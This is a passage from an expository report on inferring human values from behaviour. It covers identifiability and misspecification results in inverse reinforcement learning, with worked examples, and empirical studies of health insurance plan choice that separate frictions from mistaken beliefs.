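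Armstrong and Mindermann note that a situation can include the whole history that led up to it. That handles Maurice's case, provided somebody records which holiday he turned down. But a learner that does not know which details matter can do little with a complete record, and if it records only what seems relevant, it has already chosen how to describe the situation.

### What other evidence adds

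In one example, a poker player holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house that loses to only one possible hand, two particular tens. With 45 cards unseen, her opponent could hold any of 990 pairs, so the odds are heavily in her favour. But he has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet to see who wins.

The poker player may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and trust his confidence. Her values in the two cases are opposite, but in both she decides rationally given what she expects. Both cases are believable, unlike the anti-greedy dieter, and they differ only in what she wants and how she estimates his hand.

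Letting her see his cards would help. If she calls even when she knows that he has the tens, she is not playing for the money. But this inference depends on assumptions that people make without noticing, such as that her goal stayed the same after she saw the cards. Each kind of additional evidence depends on similar assumptions.

| Evidence | What it can help to separate | What the learner has to assume |
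|---|---|---|
| Tell her a fact and watch again | a false belief from a preference | she believes it, and it does not change what she wants |
| Watch her pursue several known goals | false beliefs from carelessness | the goals really are hers, and her beliefs stay the same |
| Ask her | a false belief from a temptation | she answers sincerely and knows the answer |
| Look at how she decides | opposite values that lead to the same choice | the observer knows what the parts of the process stand for |

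Telling a person a fact is only useful if the message informs her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn of systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the products. An advertisement and a remark about an unlocked door both change what someone does next. The learner needs assumptions about which influences are legitimate to treat the remark as a correction and the advertisement as manipulation.

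Known goals were very useful in Lunar Lander, but some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour however many known goals there are. Suppose a player believes that every move, wherever she is and whichever key she presses, is 5 percentage points more likely to end in one particular place and 5 points less likely to end in another. This belief changes the value of every key by the same amount, so it never affects her choice, whatever her goal. This example, which is the report's own, also shows that having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee an answer.

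Answers to questions are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them. A person whose planner pursued the opposite of her values could say the opposite of what she believed. Almost everybody is willing to assume that people are not like that. The more serious problem is that answers vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people assess their own values. Asking the coffee drinker whether she knew about the doors should therefore be more reliable than asking the dieter whether the doughnut was a mistake.

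Looking at how a person decides raises the problem of concepts again. Armstrong and Mindermann write the two poker players as two short programs. One estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. A reader can tell which player wants money, provided that a variable with a name like "probability of winning" is accurately named. The variables in a brain have no labels, so the observer has to find out what they mean.

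### How much behaviour reveals about beliefs

The results so far show that we cannot identify a person's beliefs from behaviour alone. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much behaviour narrows down an agent's beliefs. They focus on AI systems and begin with strong assumptions. The observer knows the agent's goal (R), the agent always makes the choice it believes is best (D is rational), and its beliefs (M) are correct about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed.

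One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of five equally common kinds of patient, A works for two and B for three, so the system prescribes B. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the same level. Which treatment will the system choose?

Only two of the five kinds of patient had that blood pressure before. B worked for both kinds and A for one, which puts B ahead by 20 percentage points of the whole population. The other three kinds, 60% of all patients, never had that blood pressure, so nobody has seen how they would respond. The system might believe that B would work for all of them and A for none, or the reverse, so it could put B's overall advantage anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = +80. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that both match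 every observation so far. In one, B works for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%, which leads to the opposite prescription.

They then loosen the assumptions one at a time. The observer can predict the system's choice only if the whole range is on one side of zero.

| What the observer assumes | B's advantage, as the system may see it (percentage points) |
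|---|---|
| Known goal, correct beliefs about everything it has tried | −40 to +80 |
| Its beliefs about what it has tried may be wrong by up to 10 points | −55 to +88 |
| It counts as good at least 90% of the results that the observer counts as good | −64 to +82 |
| Its goal may have nothing to do with the observer's | −100 to +100 |

The range in the second row is an estimate obtained by sampling. If the agent is not perfectly rational and notices only differences above a certain size, the whole range must lie at least that far from zero before the observer can rule out a choice.

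In this example, the observer cannot rule out either treatment even under the strongest assumptions. Suppose instead that four of the five kinds of patient had already had the relevant blood pressure, and that B had worked for all four and A for two. The range would then be +20 to +60, and the observer could be sure that the system would prescribe B. So how much an observer can learn depends on how much of the new environment the old one already contained.

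Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell if the system considers its own decisions fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. The possible answers always span exactly 100 points and include zero, where zero means no difference between groups. So no record of this kind can show that the system believes it is treating a group unfairly, or that it believes its treatment is close to fair.

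People are harder to predict than the agents in these calculations. The coffee drinker has a false belief about the courtyard where we watch her, so the assumption behind the first row fails. Her belief about a door is wrong by 100 points, not 10, and allowing for larger errors widens the range further.

Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might make in a new one. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, its earlier behaviour rules out no decision. An observer who uses a changed environment to tell a false belief from a bias therefore has to control what the person learns about the change. A driver who hears only that "conditions are different today" may be thinking of ice, roadworks or a police check, so whether she slows down reveals little about her view of ice.

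## How much harm each error does

A learner cannot separate a person's values from her way of deciding using behaviour alone, so it has to assume a model of how she decides. That model will be at least partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect such models to remain partly wrong outside very narrow domains, however much psychologists learn about human choice. They therefore study how wrong a model can be before the inferred values are wrong too. Researchers could make steady progress by improving their models if slight errors in a model always led to slight errors in the inferred values, but better models might not help much if a slight error could reverse those values.

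### What counts as close enough

A learner has a rule f that leads from reward functions to behaviour, and the demonstrator has her own rule g. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R̂ that makes its rule reproduce what she does:

f(R̂) = g(R)

If f and g differ, R̂ will usually differ from her true reward function R. Skalse and Abate (2022) set two standards for whether the difference matters. Under the weaker one, R̂ and R must have the same best policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is unavailable. A decision model is robust to an error if the learner meets the chosen standard whatever the demonstrator's reward function is. The model must also meet the standard when there is no error, and it must never rule out behaviour the learner sees.

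Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The second is moving reward in time, for example adding 90 today and subtracting 100 tomorrow for someone whose discount factor is 0.9 a day. The third is moving reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average the same. The discount factor determines which changes of the second kind preserve the ranking, and the dynamics determine which changes of the third kind do.

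### A wrong β and a varying β

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β still gets the whole ranking right. Suppose a woman values muesli 1 more than toast and eggs 0.5 more than toast, and she chooses with β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 2 infers differences half as large, but still ranks muesli first, eggs second and toast last.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a Boltzmann learner, this is the only kind of error that leaves the ranking intact. The true β can depend on the person's reward function, but it must be the same in every situation. Suppose she chooses between muesli and toast on hurried weekday mornings, with β = 1, and between eggs and toast at weekends, when she has time to think, with β = 4. The log odds of the better choice are β times the difference in value, so they are 1 on weekdays and 2 at weekends. She picks muesli 73% of the time and eggs 88%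 of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout treats these log odds as differences in value.

| | True value above toast | Inferred if her β is always 1 and the learner assumes 2 | Inferred if her β is 1 on weekdays and 4 at weekends and the learner assumes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muesli | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Eggs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

The learner with the fixed β concludes that eggs are her favourite. She never chooses between muesli and eggs at home, so the mistake goes uncorrected, and the learner orders the wrong breakfast at a hotel that offers only those two. A missing concept can also cause an error that goes unnoticed in one situation and does harm in another, because the concept may matter in some situations and not in others. In the robot arm experiments, β fell when people cared about something the robot could not represent.

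The learner does correctly infer that her best choice is muesli on the weekdays it has seen and eggs on the weekends it has seen. This illustrates another theorem. A Boltzmann learner recovers the best policies if and only if the demonstrator, whatever her reward function, takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action in each situation most often. This is because the learner always infers that whatever she does most often in a situation is the best thing for her to do there.

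Other decision models are less robust to error. If the learner assumes that the person chooses flawlessly, any error can make the inferred ranking wrong. Even when she does choose flawlessly, the learner can't recover the full ranking, because many reward functions have the same best action but rank the others differently. In a third common model, maximum causal entropy, the person also values keeping her choices varied, to a degree set by a weight α. The ranking inferred with this model is still correct if α is wrong, but any other error can change it.

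Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so their result about β does not conflict with the earlier finding that setting β too high is especially harmful. After five choices, a learner that overestimates β is too confident in whatever those choices suggest, but after enough choices it is confident in the right ranking. The halved differences can also mislead the learner when it compares them with a known value. In this report's own example, if the effort of fetching muesli from a distant shop has a value of −0.7 to her, the trip is worth making for a true difference of 1, but not for an inferred difference of 0.5.

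### A wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor can make the learner wrong about which policy is best. The theorem applies to every decision model that is unaffected by moving reward in time, including all three above, and to every environment in which actions affect what happens next. Their paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not always lead to nearly correct values. In 2022 they had presumed that it would.

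The later paper replaces the yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions. It removes the differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scales both functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and 0.5 means that the two are roughly unrelated. If someone switches to a policy that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high as her current one, her loss is at most a constant times the distance times the gap between her best and worst policies. Any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

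Their example has three places, one of which the agent can visit on the way to another. This version uses a party instead and adds numbers. A woman can stay at home, which is worth 0, or go to a party that is worth 90 to her in the evening and −100 the next morning. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the party is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 overall, the same as staying at home, and she goes half the time. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 can explain this by inferring that the evening and the morning are both worth 0 to her. Her actual rewards total 90 − 91 = −1 at that factor. If the evening were worth 900 and the morning −1,000, they would total −10, and she would still go half the time.

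In this example, a tiny error does damage only because the rewards almost cancel, being a hundred times larger than their sum. Most people's rewards are probably not like that. Small errors can still matter for ordinary rewards far in the future, since after 30 steps a reward is worth 39% more with a discount factor of 0.91 than with 0.9. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounters such as the dieter.

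### Wrong dynamics

The theorems about dynamics have the same form. If a decision model is unaffected by moving reward between the possible results of an action, any error about the dynamics can give the wrong best policy, and the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This is true even if the error affects only one action in one situation.

The later paper's example is a grid with a slippery floor. A walker believes that a step to the right takes her straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives her 1 for each of these results. Another gives her −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. (The second set of numbers is this report's.) Both give the mirror-image steps to the left the same rewards with the signs reversed. Given her belief, the two reward functions lead to identical behaviour. If the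 floor isn't slippery, the first makes right the best direction and the second makes it the worst. So a learner that knows the floor isn't slippery may infer the first when the second is true.

Again, small errors do serious harm only when rewards are extreme. If she expected to slip only once in a hundred steps, a slip would have to be worth 199 to make up for a penalty of 1 on the other 99 steps. The coffee drinker was completely wrong about the doors, though, so ordinary preferences were enough to mislead the learner.

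### Small errors in the observed behaviour

The learner's record of behaviour can also be slightly wrong, perhaps because it has seen only a sample. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that this too can reverse the ranking. The theorem covers every decision model in which a small change in rewards causes a small change in behaviour, provided that the learner considers all reward functions of a given size.

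At β = 1, someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.5% of the time prefers tea by 0.02. If the record has her choosing tea 49.5% of the time, the learner concludes that she prefers coffee. This completely reverses her preference, but acting on it would lose her at most 0.02. The distance doesn't reflect how small the loss is, because it scales every reward function to the same size. Excluding small reward functions doesn't help, because a person with almost no preference between the drinks may also receive a large reward that doesn't depend on her choice. In this case the theorem is a reason to distrust an inferred ranking of options that people are nearly indifferent between, but only a weak reason to expect serious harm.

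### Whether the kind of error matters

Skalse and Abate treat errors about the world and errors about how an agent decides as one kind, but their results differ from one error to another. The table shows what those results imply for a Boltzmann learner.

| What the learner gets wrong | Part of the model | Right best policies guaranteed? | Right ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| β, by the same factor everywhere | deciding | yes | yes |
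| β, because her care varies between situations | deciding | yes | no |
| Her discount factor | deciding | no | no |
| Temptation that usually wins | deciding | no | no |
| The dynamics she believes in | the world | no | no |

"No" means that the inference fails for some reward functions but not all. In the maze, the reward-only learner was wrong about what the walker knew but still correctly inferred that she preferred yellow.

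Every mistake about believed dynamics removes the guarantee, but some mistakes about how a person decides do not. This gives some support for separating concept mismatch from rationality misspecification, but the table does not divide neatly between them, because mistakes about impatience and temptation are as dangerous as mistakes about beliefs.

A better dividing line, in this report's own view, is whether the demonstrator usually does what is best for her. A careless person usually does, so a learner that copies her most frequent choice in each situation advises her well. The coffee drinker usually acts on a false belief and the dieter usually gives in to temptation, so a Boltzmann learner that misses these causes recommends their mistakes to them.

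If a learner plans with the same model it used for inference, and the environment doesn't change, it always recommends the observed person's most frequent choice. Further errors appear when someone combines the inferred rewards with a different discount factor or uses them in a new environment.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also began with a counterexample. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's policy and the one the learner assumes, and the damage by the squared distance between the parameters of the true and inferred reward functions.

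In the counterexample, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers give her more reward when a parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers give her more when θ is near 0. The learner sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is about 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 behave like Boltzmann choosers, except that they are a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. Then θ may be near 0, which would make the learner's estimate as wrong as it can be.

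The quirk hardly changes such a person's behaviour. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she lands in it about 3 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.006. The theorem extends this result to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of observations. There is always a demonstrator whose policy is as close as we like to the assumed one, in every situation and for every θ, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

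Hong and colleagues wanted to exclude cases where the learner is unlucky in what it sees, so they require each observed action to be the person's most likely one. This is a weak requirement when actions are continuous, because the most likely action can lie in an interval that the person almost never picks from. It would be much stronger with five options, because the most likely of five is chosen at least a fifth of the time. Hong and colleagues accept that their construction is adversarial, since it places the quirk exactly where the learner has data, and they consider it unlikely in practice. That seems right for quirks unrelated to the observations. Still, the result rules out a general guarantee that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

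### When the damage is bounded

Under two assumptions, Hong and colleagues prove such a promise:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × KL divergence

The divergence here is averaged over the situations the person visits, given her true reward. One assumption is that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the fit worsens at least at a rate set by c as we move away from those parameters.

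With unlimited data and under the learner's model, the true reward fits her behaviour worse than a perfect fit by exactly the KL divergence. The best-fitting reward can't do better than a perfect fit, so it fits better than the true reward by at most that amount. The difference in fit is also at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards, and combining these bounds gives the formula.

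The woman prefers muesli to toast by 1 and has β = 1, while the learner assumes β = 2 and considers differences between 0 and 1. The KL divergence is 0.083 and c is 0.42, so the squared error can be at most 0.39. The learner infers a difference of 0.5, so the actual squared error is 0.25. If the learner also considers differences up to 5, c falls to 0.0002, because strong preferences make choices nearly certain and strengthening them further hardly changes behaviour. The bound on the squared error then rises to about 910, although the squared error cannot exceed 25 in that range.

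The measure of damage is also questionable, because it counts the harmless halving in this example as an error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* makes the same objection and adds that two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. It also argues that the true reward is rarely the only one that fits the behaviour, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds.

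Hong and colleagues give a case where it fails. On a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move if the reward at the goal is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who goes up may therefore value the goal either a little or a lot, and the rewards in between explain the move less well.

They also show that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics or, for a short-sighted demonstrator, to the error in the discount factor. Like the performance bound for construals, these bounds are too loose. With the settings of their own grid experiment, an error of one percentage point in the chance of slipping gives a bound of 1,500, although the true divergence could not exceed a few hundred.

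### Simulated grids and ten people

The same 2022 paper tests whether ordinary biases behave like the favourable theorem or the counterexample. In three 8-by-4 grids, a simulated demonstrator could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Lava lay in between, and 30% of her moves went in the wrong direction. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, from 64 possible values between 1 and 4. The demonstrator had one of two biases, at varying strengths. She either underestimated the chance of slipping, which made her too keen on the goal, or discounted future rewards too steeply, which made her settle for the nearer square. In both cases, the error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

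They found the same in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations. One simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and another had not finished learning to fly.

The researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumes skilled flying would tend to place their goal too close to the middle. The researchers then gave the learner a blend of two models, one of a near-optimal pilot and one of the human players. As the share of the human model rose, the error in the inferred goal position fell, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the blended model did great damage.

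This is good evidence that common biases don't behave like the billion-fold quirk, but weaker evidence about inferring values in general. At the end of the blending, the learner's model is exactly the human one, so the error had to shrink eventually, and the experiment tested only whether it shrank smoothly along one path. The learner also had to infer only one number each time, the value of a goal, so it could never have proposed a large reward for one step and a nearly equal penalty for the next, as in the party example. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the learner considers fewer reward functions. For instance, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes the best policy.

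The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A learner with a short list of possible rewards is fairly safe from small errors in its model of the person, as long as the person's true reward is on the list.

### A reward that is not on the list

That proviso excludes the hardest form of concept mismatch, in which the person cares about a feature that the learner lacks. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* assumes that the true reward function is among those the learner considers, whether the learner considers every reward function it can write down or only some. Hong and colleagues also assume that the learner considers the true reward function. None of the theorems in either paper bounds the harm when this assumption is false.

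A simple calculation, which is not in either paper, illustrates the harm. Suppose the driver who takes the scenic road assigns a utility of −1 to ten extra minutes and 2 to a view, with β = 1. On some trips the longer road has a view, and on others neither road does. The learner records only minutes.

| Share of trips with a view on the longer road | How often she takes the longer road | Inferred value of ten extra minutes (true value −1) |
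|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | +1 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| A quarter | 38% | −0.47 |
| None | 27% | −1 |

Even though the learner's decision model is exactly right, its inference can be anywhere from correct to completely reversed, depending on which trips are in the record. Restricting the list of possible rewards doesn't help. If the learner rules out rewards for wasting time, it will infer from the trips in the first row that the driver doesn't care how long she drives.

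Researchers have since relaxed other assumptions, but most still assume that the expert's reward belongs to a known class. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) keeps this assumption while allowing for an expert whose behaviour the learner cannot reproduce. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes reward inference as often highly brittle when the behavioural model is wrong, and proposes doing without such a model. Its learner trains on behaviour in tasks whose rewards are known or can be labelled, and learns directly which rewards go with which behaviour. The learner therefore doesn't have to choose between a false belief and a bias as the explanation for behaviour. But someone has to label the rewards, and the labels will omit any feature the labeller has not thought of, such as the view.

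*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses the ambiguity in the party and slippery floor examples. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment often lead to different behaviour in another, so the paper's learner chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates. It tries each available environment in turn until its estimate is reliable, then picks the one it expects to be most informative. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. In the party example, it would help to see what the woman does when a party isn't followed by a bad morning.

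Their guarantees assume that the expert behaves optimally in each environment, apart from a known amount of randomness. An extension allows for worse behaviour, but adds an error proportional to how much the expert loses by it. A person who misjudges every new environment, as the coffee drinker might, could lose a great deal. The guarantees also assume that the learner knows which features the reward depends on, so the method cannot add the view to them. Varied trips would at least expose the problem, because the inferred value of ten extra minutes would be +1 on roads with a view and −1 everywhere else.

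## Choosing the wrong remedy: health insurance

Economists infer how much people dislike risk from the insurance they buy, and employers and governments use the results to decide which policies to offer. Someone who pays $300 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $2,000 pays $100 more than her average loss would be, so avoiding the risk seems to be worth at least $100 to her. The inference assumes that she understands the policy and chooses accordingly. If she doesn't, the economist gets her values wrong and may also recommend the wrong remedy.

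### A plan that no attitude to risk explains

American health plans usually charge a premium, which the buyer pays regardless of her medical bills, and have a deductible, the amount she must pay toward those bills before the insurer starts paying. Suppose plan A has a premium of $1,000 and a deductible of $1,000, and plan B has a premium of $1,600 and a deductible of $500. Plan B's premium is $600 higher, but its lower deductible saves the buyer at most $500, because both plans pay everything above the deductible.

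| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with plan A | Total cost with plan B | Extra cost of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $600 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $2,100 | $600 |
| $800 | $1,800 | $2,100 | $300 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,000 | $2,100 | $100 |

Economists call plan B dominated because plan A leaves the buyer better off in every case. Plan A is therefore the better choice however much she dislikes risk and however likely she thinks she is to fall ill.

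A learner that can adjust only its estimate of the buyer's attitude to risk will still find an attitude that fits best. Suppose the buyer has a 90% chance of no bills and a 10% chance of bills above $1,000. Plan B is worse by $550 on average for someone indifferent to risk, and by $100 for someone who cares only about the worst case. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, with β = 1 and values in hundreds of dollars, the first person buys plan B 0.4% of the time and the second 27% of the time. A single purchase therefore multiplies the odds of extreme fear of risk, relative to indifference, by 66. The learner would then advise the buyer to refuse almost any gamble because she bought a plan that offered no protection worth having.

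### A menu full of bad bargains

*Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2015), published in 2017 as *Choose to Lose*, examined a large American firm whose 23,894 employees could choose from a new menu of 48 health plans. The plans differed only in the premium and in how employee and insurer shared the bills. The firm had priced them so that nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a higher one.

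Most employees chose dominated plans, and the excess cost came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Low earners were more likely to make this mistake. Most employees did not move to a better plan the following year. Most would have done better if the firm had enrolled everyone in the plan with the best average value.

A plan that costs more over the year could still suit a low earner with no savings, because the premium comes out of each month's pay in small amounts, while a $1,000 bill arrives all at once. Bhargava and colleagues tested this kind of explanation, along with others, by asking people to make hypothetical choices between plans. They concluded that informed preferences for low deductibles were not the main reason people chose the more expensive plans.

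They also offered people far simpler menus, and the choices were much the same. If the effort of searching through 48 combinations had been the problem, a short menu should have mostly solved it. They instead attribute the choices to a poor understanding of health insurance. The experiments are good evidence that the length of the menu was not the main cause, though nobody had real money at stake. The experiments are weaker evidence against effort in general, because a buyer choosing between two plans still has to work out what each would cost in a year of good health and a year of bad health. She may not know how to do the sums, or may not bother.

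Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimated that the high-deductible plan also financially dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of the firms they studied, typically saving employees over $500 a year. They suggest that employers produce this pattern unintentionally, by charging employees for the difference in average cost between the two plans. If sicker people choose the low-deductible plan, its average cost rises, and the gap in premiums can exceed the most that a lower deductible could save. A buyer who assumes that a more expensive plan must protect her better is using a sensible rule of thumb that fails for these plans.

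### Asking employees what they knew

Fear of risk can't explain why someone chooses a dominated plan, but most choices are less clear-cut. Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied a firm with over 50,000 employees where fear of risk could have explained the choices, and asked how much it did explain. The figures below are from their working paper, Handel and Kolstad (2013).

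The firm offered two main plans with the same doctors and treatments. The comprehensive plan charged no premium and paid for all care within its network. The high-deductible plan put $3,750 into a family's health savings account. The family then paid the first $3,750 of its bills and 10% of the rest, up to $6,250 in total. So a family with no bills gained $3,750 by choosing the high-deductible plan, and a family with very large bills lost $2,500.

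In 2011, 35% of employees would have been better off financially with the high-deductible plan, or 60% if they had also saved half of the extra tax-free amount it allowed. Only 11% chose the plan. From these choices alone, an economist would conclude that the employees were very afraid of risk, although about half of them earned at least $125,000 a year.

Handel and Kolstad sent a survey to 4,500 employees a few months after they had chosen, and 1,661 replied. They linked each person's answers to her plan and medical claims, and weighted the answers to match the firm's actual mix of plans. Only 35% knew that the two plans gave access to the same doctors and treatments. Another 12% thought the comprehensive plan gave more access, and 47% were not sure. (The introduction to the working paper gives 20% and 30% for these last two groups, which does not match its own table.)

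Among people who knew that both plans gave the same access, 23% chose the high-deductible plan, compared with 6% of those who thought the comprehensive plan gave more. Yet a similar share of each group, 30 to 40%, would have gained from the high-deductible plan even without extra savings. Expectations about paperwork mattered too. Among people in the comprehensive plan, 29% expected the high-deductible plan to take more than 20 hours of their time, compared with 6% of those who had already been in it.

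To estimate attitudes to risk, Handel and Kolstad assumed that each employee picks the plan she expects to be best, given her beliefs about the plans. The joint learner does the same in the maze when it replaces the true map with the walker's own. Unlike the joint learner, Handel and Kolstad had asked people about their beliefs, so they did not need to infer them from the choices.

They translate the results into an even bet: if a person has a 50% chance of winning $1,000, what 50% chance of a loss would make her indifferent to the bet? Under their model of risk, the loss L satisfies

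e^(−1000γ) + e^(Lγ) = 2

where γ measures her dislike of risk. At γ = 0.0016, L is $367. When γ is close to 0, she accepts a loss of nearly $1,000. The last column of the table shows how much average harm, in dollars per person, each estimate implies from the added risk if the firm moves everyone to the high-deductible plan.

| What the model includes | Loss that balances a 50% chance of $1,000 | Harm from added risk |
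|---|---|---|
| Health risk and attitude to risk only | $367 | $511 |
| Also the tendency to stay in last year's plan | $812 | $148 |
| Also the survey answers on knowledge and hassle | $913 | $62 |

The largest change comes from the second row, which needs no survey because the firm's records already allow a comparison between new employees and those who had an existing plan they could stay in. The survey then lowers γ from about 0.00023 to 0.000095, cutting the remaining estimate of risk aversion by more than half. Wrongly believing that the comprehensive plan gave better access led people to give up an average of $2,267 more to have it than correctly informed people did. Without the survey, a learner would attribute that extra money to risk aversion.

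Employees were surveyed after they had chosen their plans, which weakens this evidence somewhat. Someone who chose the comprehensive plan may then tell herself that it has better doctors, so that the belief results from the choice. Handel and Kolstad discuss this possibility and also warn that the direction of the correction depends on the setting. If employees had wrongly believed that the high-deductible plan had the better doctors, leaving out that belief would have made them look less risk-averse than they were.

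### Frictions and mental gaps

Whether an employer can help badly informed people by informing them depends on why they are badly informed. In *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, Handel and Schwartzstein (2018) divide the reasons into two kinds. Frictions are obstacles to getting and using information, such as the time it takes to search, the trouble of switching, and the limited attention that people sensibly save for other things. Mental gaps are wrong ideas about how things work, or failures to think of relevant facts when choosing. Handel and Schwartzstein argue that most of the highly cited research on the resulting losses assumes one mechanism or lumps several together, without testing which is at work.

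Two employees could both buy plan B every year for different reasons. The first thinks there may be a better plan, but she puts the chance at one in ten and the saving at $500. She therefore expects an evening of comparing plans to save her $50, and she would rather keep the evening free. The second is convinced that a low deductible always saves money in the end. Both incur the same excess costs. The table gives this report's own predictions of how each would respond to five remedies.

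| Remedy | She is saving effort | She thinks a low deductible always saves money |
|---|---|---|
| A much shorter menu | probably finds plan A | buys plan B again |
| $100 for spending an hour on the choice | finds plan A | compares carefully and buys plan B again |
| A worked example of total costs | finds plan A if it takes a minute to read | finds plan A if she reads it and believes it |
| Plan A as the default | stays in plan A | may go to the trouble of switching back |
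| Withdrawing plan B | is better off | is better off, but may feel cheated |

Defaults work partly because changing them takes effort, so they suit the first employee better than the second, who thinks she has a reason to make that effort.

The finding that simpler menus left choices much the same fits the second column. The firm in the other study also provides some evidence. It had promoted the financial advantages of the high-deductible plan since introducing it in 2009, and had told employees plainly that both plans had the same network. By 2012 the plan's share had reached only 17%, and 32% of those in the comprehensive plan knew that the networks were the same. A few years of ordinary communication had not done much, although this alone does not show whether people ignored the messages or misread them.

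The survey answers give a further clue about whether employees faced frictions or mental gaps. In this report we interpret "not sure" as a sign of a friction and a wrong answer as a sign of a mental gap, though there are exceptions, since a person can be unsure because she has no idea that there is anything to find out. When asked for the deductible of the high-deductible plan, 51% of employees were not sure and 22% gave a wrong figure, as we would expect if most had never looked it up. But when asked how much $1,000 is worth in pre-tax dollars, 45% answered wrongly and only 15% correctly. Among people who had been in the high-deductible plan for at least a year, 73% knew how much the firm paid into their accounts, but only 17% could answer the tax question.

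*Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses a survey and the records of a large public university from 2014 to 2017 to study how and why choosing a dominated health plan is linked to missing out on money an employer would have added to retirement savings. If the same people do both, a confusing insurance menu cannot be the whole cause, and rewriting the menu will not change their retirement savings.

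### How this maps onto the two errors

Mental gaps are a good match for concept mismatch. An employee who mistakenly believes the comprehensive plan has more doctors is choosing reasonably given that belief, like the coffee drinker who doesn't know about the doors. Frictions are a less good match for rationality misspecification.

The second match fails in most cases. The employee who saves her evening has an incomplete picture of the menu, so a learner that assumes she knows all of it makes a concept mismatch about her as well. The learner also leaves the worth of her evening out of her values. The way she decides needs no correction. Inattention can be either a friction or a mental gap in the economists' sense. The driver in the earlier example who leaves ice out of her picture to save effort faces a friction, while her colleague with a fixed bias against noticing ice has a mental gap.

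Temptation and delay are harder to classify. Suppose an employee knows that a half-hour form would save her $50 a month, and every month she means to fill it in next month. She has the information and understands it. A learner that can explain her delay only by frictions must conclude that avoiding the form is worth more to her than the $600 she would save over the year. But if she counts everything in the future at half its value, and the savings arrive at the end of each month, she will delay as long as avoiding the effort is worth more than $50 to her. If she fills in the form today, she counts the effort in full. If she waits a month, she counts half the effort plus half of the $50 she loses. The learner's error is rationality misspecification, and the remedy for her delay is a deadline. A shorter form might also help, so she could easily be mistaken for someone with high search costs.

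A mental gap is a fact about the employee, whereas concept mismatch is a difference between her and the learner. An economist who shared her false belief about the doctors would have no mismatch with her and would estimate her fear of risk correctly. He would still be a poor adviser, because the same false belief would lead him to recommend the comprehensive plan.

### Acting on the diagnosis

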